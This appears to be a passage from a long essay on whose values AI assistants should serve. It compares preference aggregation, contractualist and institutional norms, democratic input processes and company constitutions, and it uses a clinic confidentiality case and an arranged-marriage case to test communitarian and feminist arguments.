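*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. Each person acts first, and the robot then infers a reward function for each of them and maximizes the sum. A single person would want the same thing as the robot, but when there are several, each would like the robot to favor her, so she has a reason to exaggerate her preferences. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that almost any procedure with more than two possible outcomes has this problem unless it lets one person decide. The paper shows that a computer can quickly work out how a person can gain the most by misleading a common learning method. Its real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters fed Tay extreme material, and within a day it was mixing racist remarks into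 its posts.

One proposal is to learn from behavior that has consequences of its own. In a one-step task where every reward is a whole number no higher than M, a person who lies loses at least 1 in her own work and gains at most M from the robot. If she cares more than M times as much about her own work as about the robot's, she never benefits from lying. Weaker stakes also reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that made lying worthwhile fell from a third to a ninth once the direct consequences of a vote counted as much as its result. This solution suits jobs people do anyway, but it doesn't extend to surveys, where a nurse can say she adores gossip without giving anything up.

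RLHF pools people's judgments without adding up their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many annotators' comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. If the ten staff compare a gossiping answer with a discreet one, and choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the gossiping answer wins about 55 percent of the time. If the three who lose 2 each from the gossiping answer lost 20 instead, it would still win 51 percent of the time, because a person who loathes an answer can at most reject it every time.

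In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell himself lists aggregation among the open problems for assistance games, including what to do about malicious preferences and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

### Would better data settle the clinic's case?

Better data would remove some of the conflict. The sum of +1 covered only the staff, and including two patients who each lose 1 would change it to −1. The designer had decided the result by choosing whose preferences to count, before the assistant learned anything.

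The total also depends on which preferences people are asked to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern a person's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which include her moral views. The seven reported only what they would enjoy. If each of them also thinks that gossip about patients is wrong, and this reduces her figure from 1 to 0.2, the total is 1.4 − 6 = −4.6.

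Even selfish staff might choose confidentiality if the designer asked about a general rule, because everyone who works at the clinic is also a patient somewhere. If gossip in every clinic would bring a person 1 unit of benefit at work and 2 units of harm as a patient, she is better off without it. A preferentist can therefore explain the unanimous answer by saying that the ten were judging a single act the first time and comparing rules the second time.

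This is a good reply, and it probably holds for most real clinics. But on the all-things-considered figures, 31 staff members who gain 0.2 each would outweigh the three who lose 2 each, and gossip would become right again. Someone who believes in a duty of confidentiality doesn't think it lapses when the audience gets large enough. The preferentist can point out that a city may close a street for a marathon although a few residents hate it. The two disagree about whether confidentiality can be outweighed in the same way, and they can't settle that with more figures of the same kind.

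A designer could also multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum with this contractualist rule and found that people strongly preferred the compromises the rule produces. Suppose everyone at the clinic starts with a utility of 3. Without gossip the product is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. With gossip it is 4 to the seventh power times 1 cubed, or 16,384, so the rule selects confidentiality. If everyone starts at 20, however, gossip has the higher product. The rule protects people whom a decision would leave with very little, which is often what matters, but confidentiality isn't supposed to depend on how well off the patients are.

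### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than aim to satisfy their aggregated preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a clinic's AI assistant would follow rules for handling records. Reinecke and Earp similarly observe that people expect different things of a stranger, a friend and a colleague in the same situation.

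Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal general-purpose assistant that stays uncertain about what its user wants and leaves the decision to her when her options have no clear ranking. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. It still learns her preferences, but the norms determine what it may do with them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their view contractualist, because the norms get their authority from terms that each affected person could reasonably accept. Some people may therefore have a veto. They suggest one for copyright holders, regardless of what most users would enjoy, and a clinic could give patients the same power over their records. They also argue, on practical grounds, that no company or government has much incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, but many gain from rules that stop their machines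 from harming one another. People can agree on such rules without agreeing on a single scale for valuing all outcomes.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would often let each group run its own system, provided it does little harm to outsiders. They also allow designers to use norms that people *would* agree to. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because a designer who works out what the patients would have accepted has to rely on her own idea of what is reasonable, and the patients may never hear about it.

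### Institutions that classify conduct

In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that human groups hold together because their members coordinate on shared judgments of what is acceptable. Institutions produce these judgments, which for her include both the courts and an argument at work about who left the milk out.

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay she wrote with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the mechanism. An institution classifies some conduct as punishable. Ordinary members of the group then punish it through criticism, exclusion or force, even when it didn't harm them personally. They do so because they expect others to do the same, and people avoid conduct they expect others to punish. For this to work, the classifications have to be stable, general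 and clear, but the group also has to be able to change them. For example, most places now require seatbelts, but few did fifty years ago.

Hadfield concludes that a machine needs what she calls normative competence, the ability to join an unfamiliar group and work out what it enforces. A list of norms is not enough, because there are too many of them, they are too local and they change too quickly. Her example is an image generator that has learned not to draw only white men and applies that rule to German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would ask whether the client was a history professor or was casting a musical.

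So far machines are poor at learning a group's norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model as a newcomer in a group of agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The group enforced one of 48 invented norms, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. When a newcomer broke the norm, agents who knew it replied "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they used a frontier model. Adding a component that looked for norms helped a good deal.

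The team then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the norm, even when copying hurt them. With answers limited to 200 words and habits such as opening with a sonnet, the best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The norms were arbitrary by design, so an assistant would probably recognize confidentiality more easily than a made-up word. The result still matters for an assistant that joins a particular clinic, because much of what it has to learn there is equally arbitrary.

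A more competent machine might do worse at the clinic, because if the seven gossips exclude anyone who keeps quiet, it will learn that the staff punish discretion. Hadfield and her co-authors answer that wider institutions limit narrower ones. US law lets a religious group shun members for immodest dress but not beat its children, and medical law likewise overrides the staff's norms. This answer depends on the wider institution being better than the narrower one.

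### Appropriateness

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a broader account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends than at the office, and likewise a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service one. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* describes a machine's failures as failures to fit a particular context, because societies consist of communities whose values will continue to differ.

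Leibo also explains in an online discussion that economic models usually take preferences as given, whereas in his theory conventions, norms and institutions cause people's personal values. Russell similarly suggests that people partly absorb their preferences from those around them, by a process like inverse reinforcement learning. But he wants machines to serve those preferences, while Leibo and colleagues want machines to behave appropriately. Their theory is not independent support for Hadfield's view, since the acknowledgments credit her with a critical part in most of the ideas.

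### Duties nobody signed

Hadfield's and Leibo's theories can explain part of the obligation claim, which is how people come to have duties they never agreed to. A nurse inherits a duty of confidentiality when she joins the profession, and her colleagues hold her to it. But both theories describe what a group treats as a duty, and groups have treated terrible things as duties. Hadfield's model also assumes that everybody is self-interested, so it would equally fit the society described earlier, whose judge rules consistently only because she is paid to.

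The contractualists argue that a person should follow a norm if she could not reasonably reject its terms, even if she never agreed to them. They base this duty on fair terms between people rather than on membership in a family or a congregation. Their view resembles the social contract that Sandel attacked, so the critics of preferences are divided between those who appeal to a contract and those who appeal to tradition.

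The case for a contract is clearest when strangers share an AI system. The clinic's staff and patients may include Catholics, Muslims and people with no religion, and none of them has a reason to accept a rule merely because it belongs to someone else's tradition. But they can all accept confidentiality for their own reasons. A contract also gives the patients standing to object, which adding up preferences or following the staff's customs did not.

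A defender of tradition can reply that the people negotiating did not invent confidentiality. Doctors have sworn to keep patients' secrets since the Hippocratic oath, and the ten staff name the rule at once because they learned it from that tradition. Without it, they would have only their interests to bargain with, and the split between the seven and the three would return. If the staff and all the current patients agreed to sell the records of patients who have died, they would all gain, but the sale would still seem wrong. The contractualist can answer that the dead patients could reasonably have rejected it. That is true because of what the clinic owed them, so their agreement seems to add little.

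Most of the norms people propose probably have to come from traditions, and agreement limits what one group may impose on another.

### Asking the public

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies and governments could commission democratic processes to guide AI. The best-known trial is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team identified two opinion groups, kept the statements with broad support in both, and trained a model on those statements.

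About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in the company's. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's list, and it did equally well on tests of language, math and helpfulness. But the two groups could not agree on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. The public's list therefore included neither a statement that put the common good first nor one that put individual liberty first, so the procedure produced no norm on the question that divides communitarians from liberals. The participants also voted without discussing the statements, so the list records where their opinions already overlapped.

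The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), comes closer to deliberation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views often moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample gave similar results.

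A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the participants never spoke to each other directly. The system also chooses its drafts by predicting individual rankings and combining them with a voting rule, so it still relies on aggregation. But people now rank statements made on behalf of the group, which they can also criticize. At the clinic, people would vote on drafts of a confidentiality rule instead of on the gossip.

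In a related exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested requests. It then compared their rankings with the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes they suggested and declined others. OpenAI used people's preferences as evidence about norms but made the final decision itself.

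### Principles that companies write

Leading laboratories now rely heavily on written principles to train their models. In Anthropic's constitutional method, introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then uses the same list to compare pairs of answers. Those comparisons train a reward model, as human comparisons do in RLHF. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons for the conduct it wants and keeps only a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those businesses' instructions above users'. Company staff write both documents, with some outside comment.

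The objection to preferences therefore no longer applies in its simplest form. A clinic assistant that follows such a document should refuse to gossip, no matter how many of the staff would enjoy it. The objection still applies within the document's limits, where the assistant mostly helps the user get what she wants. For example, the son who prefers football to visiting his father would probably still get his pitch.

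Hadfield has a different objection to written principles, which is that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to settle what general phrases such as "due process" mean. Those phrases are general so that they can last. If a patient tells a clinic's AI assistant that he is going to hurt his brother, one principle would require the assistant to protect his privacy and another would require it to prevent harm. A nurse could turn to an ethics committee or the courts, whose rulings would guide the next clinic. The assistant has to decide on its own in the middle of a conversation, and the company may later revise the principles. The abstract of *Alignment is social*, Hadfield's talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes juries to oversee how models behave. A jury could rule on the patient's case, but someone would first have to decide who should serve on it.

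## Which community counts, and what protects its dissenters?

Anyone who wants machines to follow a community's values, rather than each person's preferences, has to decide which community counts and who speaks for it. These choices matter most when members of a community want opposite things from the same machine.

Suppose a family shares an AI assistant. The parents have found a husband for their daughter, who is 24, and expect the wedding next spring. They ask the assistant to book a hall and help them persuade her. The same evening, she asks it how to tell them no.

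### One marriage, three assistants

One possible assistant serves the daughter's preferences. Marrying the man is worth 1 to her. Refusing is worth 3 if her parents accept her decision and −2 if they cut her off. If p is the probability that they cut her off, refusing has an expected value of 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p, which is greater than the value of marrying when p is below 0.4.

At p = 0.2, refusing is worth 2, so the assistant helps her write to her parents. When they threaten to disown her, p rises to 0.6 and refusing is worth 0, so the assistant helps her choose a dress. It serves her preferences correctly both times, but because it takes her options as given, her parents get their way by making refusing worse for her.

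Another assistant follows the family's norms and reminds her that the marriage will join two families who will help raise her children and look after one another in old age. These benefits are real, and a young person deciding alone may underrate them. But the assistant's advice depends on whose account of the norms it accepts. Her parents say that daughters obey, while an aunt who turned down two suitors says that parents propose and daughters decide.

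A third assistant takes no position on the marriage and protects the daughter's ability to leave. It keeps her questions private, explains her legal rights and helps her find work and a place to stay if she wants them. It will book the hall for her parents but won't help them write threats. Suppose a job and a cousin's spare room raise the value of being cut off from −2 to 0.5. At p = 0.6, refusing is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, so she refuses. A legal right to leave would not have been enough by itself, because she already had that right when being cut off was worth −2.

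Her parents could object that this assistant isn't neutral either, because a community may struggle to ask anything difficult of members who can leave without losing anything. They have a point, but the third assistant places very little burden on a willing family. If the marriage were worth 4 to the daughter, she would marry with or without the spare room.

### Who speaks for the community?

The daughter belongs to her family, a congregation, a circle of university friends and a country whose laws let her marry whom she likes. These groups disagree about the wedding, and knowing that she got her values from communities doesn't settle which of them should prevail. Communitarians also disagree about which group is relevant. Sandel has suggested that communitarians would be more willing than liberals to let a town ban pornographic bookstores, but a town is very different from a family. Walzer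 thinks community no longer exists in modern society at anything like full strength. If he is right, a designer who looks for the community behind a user's values will often find several weak ones.

Gutmann was more worried about strong communities. In "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985), she joked that the critics want people to live in Salem without believing in witches. Salem, the Massachusetts town that hanged nineteen people for witchcraft in 1692, had many shared values, and its dissenters needed rights against their neighbors. Gutmann argued that communal values should supplement basic liberal rights rather than replace them. In the marriage case, an assistant might follow the family's customs about the ceremony and how to address the elders, but let the daughter decide whether to marry.

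The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultural groups. Much of what a culture passes on concerns marriage, children and the home, so women often have the most to lose when outsiders defer to it. In the 1999 version, Okin also warns against letting older women speak for younger ones, because older women often help enforce the rules they once suffered under. A designer who asked the daughter's mother and grandmother about the family's norms would have consulted women and could still have missed the daughter's view.

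In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas agrees that feminism is in tension with tolerating communities that may not respect women's interests. He has elsewhere defended broad toleration of such groups as long as their members are free to leave. Okin answered this kind of argument in a 2002 article on rights of exit. She argued that girls are often the least able to leave because their families may give them less schooling, marry them early and raise them to find leaving unthinkable. The daughter's numbers support Okin's argument, since freedom to leave protected her only once she had a room and an income.

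In "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989), Marilyn Friedman, another feminist philosopher, agreed with communitarians that social relationships make people who they are. But she objected that communitarians usually have in mind families, neighborhoods and nations, which people mostly don't choose and which have often treated women badly. She pointed to friendships and other chosen communities, where people can find support for questioning the ones they were born into. The daughter's university friends may have shaped her as much as her congregation did. A communitarian who says that her "real" values are her family's has to explain why the earlier influence should count for more.

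Consulting a community more widely helps, but it also creates problems. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study that asked historically disadvantaged groups in the United States for rules for AI and found that these differed from developers' rules. Li also warns that when alignment depends on participation, its quality may depend on the social infrastructure a group already has, which could deepen existing inequalities. Participation can also be unequal within a congregation, where the members with the most time and standing are likely to attend the meeting about the assistant.

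### Criticism from inside

Communitarians can reply that a tradition contains more than its most powerful members say it does. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), Walzer argues that effective critics usually appeal to values their audience already holds. His example is the prophet Amos, who condemned the rich of Israel for breaking a covenant they claimed to honor.

The daughter may be able to do the same. If her family is Catholic, for example, she could point out that canon law treats a marriage as invalid if someone enters it because of force or grave fear. Her parents would find this harder to dismiss than a lecture on autonomy. An assistant could help her find such arguments if it knew her family's tradition well, but not if it had only learned how most families behave.

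In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre explains how such arguments can change a tradition. A tradition enters what he calls an epistemological crisis when it stops making progress on its own problems by its own methods. To resolve the crisis, it has to solve those problems, explain why it could not solve them before, and preserve continuity with its central beliefs.

Imagine that the congregation arranges marriages to create stable homes, but more and more couples separate. A reformer argues that the old matches lasted because the couples had grown up in the same village. Now that families have moved to different cities, he says, parents should keep proposing matches but let the couple spend a year getting to know each other and then decide. If this works, the tradition has improved by its own standards. MacIntyre also allows that a tradition may fail to solve such a problem,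 and that its members may then have good reason to accept a rival tradition's answer.

These replies are persuasive against anyone who thinks following a tradition means never changing it. They also count against an assistant that simply obeys the parents. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer wrote that when people disagree about what their shared goods mean, a just society has to be faithful to the disagreement and provide institutional channels for expressing it. By that standard, an assistant should tell the daughter that her aunt and her parents interpret the family's norm differently.

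But reform may take generations, and the daughter has only until spring. Some traditions may also contain nothing that helps her. Internal critics must be able to speak without being ruined for it, and Kymlicka's requirement that people be free to question any attachment therefore protects the critics Walzer and MacIntyre rely on.

### When people learn to want less

The daughter might also say yes and mean it, as many people do when their families arrange a marriage. Her agreement is harder to interpret if she has never had reason to expect a choice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) quotes Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people from more fortunate backgrounds. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Gabriel warns that an AI system that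 responds to them could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a laborer in the Indian state of Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for less money than men earned for lighter work. She did not protest, because she thought that was how things were. An AI in an assistance game could learn her preferences perfectly and conclude that her wages needed no attention.

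Asking her community would not have helped, since she had learned to expect so little by living under the customs of the kiln and the village. The same goes for a daughter who has learned that good daughters have no opinion about their marriages. Her stated preference and her family's norm would both favor the wedding. An assistant might treat them as two independent pieces of evidence, when both come from the same upbringing.

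This gives designers a reason to examine what shaped people's preferences, but it also tempts them to dismiss any choice they dislike. The philosopher Serene Khader tries to prevent that in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011).

Khader treats a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that work against flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She also stresses that people who accept bad terms are often bargaining sensibly. The daughter agreed to marry because her parents had threatened to disown her, so she was making the best of her options, and her wishes had not adapted.

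An assistant can partly test for adaptation by improving a person's conditions and asking again. It could talk to the daughter privately, tell her what other women in her congregation have done and help her find a way to support herself. If she still wants the marriage, that is much better evidence of her own preference than a yes in front of her parents. But a few weeks of new options can't undo an upbringing, and the assistant's suggestions may influence her too.

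### How much do members of a group disagree?

These problems would matter less if most communities agreed internally. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice among up to four models.

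The team also simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, Americans as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was higher than with a representative group, but non-white Americans were worse off. If a council of elders chose for a congregation, average satisfaction could likewise be high while a minority was unhappy.

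Kirk and colleagues also found that people's preferences differed even when they asked nearly identical questions. One group of such questions, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. The study's participants all spoke English, and the instructions encouraged them to raise controversial subjects, so everyday disagreement may be milder.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales, from traditional to secular or from valuing security to valuing self-expression. Political scientists had found that these scales explain many differences between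 countries in the World Values Survey. In this study, the scales did not explain differences between countries, but people's choices varied widely within each country.

Some of that variation is probably chance. Each person saw roughly seven requests on each scale, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone picked a model's default answer. Americans picked the default 61 percent of the time, which leaves about three choices per scale for a typical American, and scores based on three choices would vary a lot even if everyone picked at random. The countries may also look similar because the requests were mild, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Countries probably differ more about arranged marriage than about travel tips. Still, the result fits the cooking game, where group membership explained little of how much people shared, and it suggests that a user's nationality is a poor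 guide to the advice she wants.

The same study supports one communitarian complaint. In English, nearly all of the 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expressive answers, and their scores matched those of only 41 percent of people. On average, four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. So an assistant with no instructions about community may already favor the daughter over her parents. Collecting more preferences won't correct this if annotators never see an answer that her parents would choose. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent.

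### Can anyone check whose values a model follows?

A company might promise that its assistant respects a particular culture. To test such promises, researchers often give a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people from that culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the results depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

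In one study, five leading models of the time answered 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's outlook to another's just because the questions were formatted differently.

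Instructing the models to answer as people from a given country didn't solve the problem. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94. These ratios may exaggerate the failure. A country's figures summarize many people, which smooths out extreme answers, so a real individual might also look far from every country.

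Khan and colleagues also examined an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked countries when forced to favor one over another, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. An evaluator could create a cultural bias in the same way by asking whether a daughter should obey her parents or follow her own wishes, without allowing a third answer.

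They also found that grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. Likewise, an assistant told that the parents are devout shouldn't infer their views on marriage from that alone.

Newer models may be steadier, but the problem with the method remains. A more useful test of the family's assistant would be to have the daughter and her parents each make their requests in many wordings, and check whether the assistant keeps her confidence and refuses to write threats every time.

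### A community's beliefs or a fixed floor

Gabriel compares several possible targets for alignment, including instructions, preferences, interests and values. He suggests it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, even if no objective moral facts support them. Shared values help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable, and following them would often stop an AI from serving one person's malicious goals.

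Gabriel would limit this deference, however. He writes that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even when a society widely supports those practices. He looks for these constraints in human rights, which people from different traditions can accept for different reasons. But he admits that rights against harm give limited guidance, though they have wide support. He also acknowledges that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear how they apply to an AI.

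Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want a firmer limit. They argue that some very widely held values don't deserve an AI's help, and cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They propose a fixed floor instead. An AI should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can't break these constraints to get better results, though it can always refuse. Above the floor, it should adapt to local customs and to legitimate differences, such as how much weight people give to family.

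The floor would protect the daughter in some ways. The assistant could not tell her that the groom has a job if he doesn't, even if the lie would lead to a happy marriage. In England and Wales, where forcing someone to marry has been a crime since 2014, the assistant could not help her parents coerce her. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help, so the assistant would help the parents write a persuasive appeal to their daughter and help her write a firm refusal. The floor requires honesty with both of them but doesn't settle whose request should prevail.

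Kazeev and Phan defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias by saying that each part of it can be checked against an external benchmark, as accuracy can be checked against the facts, whereas values such as gender roles have no such benchmark. But they also say that a disagreement is legitimate if no external benchmark settles it and neither side violates the floor. By that test, a truthful and lawful assistant could treat a daughter's duty to obey as one legitimate view among others. Kazeev and Phan clearly want to exclude caste segregation and misogyny, but they need a principle about how people may treat one another to do so reliably, and honesty and competence don't supply one.

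Human rights go some way toward supplying a shared standard for protecting dissenters. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. A daughter and her parents might all accept this rule and still disagree about whether a threat to disown her if she refuses a marriage makes her consent unfree. Gabriel warns that shared principles can hide such disagreements.

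For this family, a reasonable design would combine the two proposals and add a practical right to leave. The assistant would learn the family's customs and explain them fairly, including the aunt's version. It wouldn't lie to anyone, and it would treat the daughter's consent as necessary whatever her relatives prefer. It would also keep her conversations private even if her parents pay for the account, because she can't safely ask about leaving if they can read the question.
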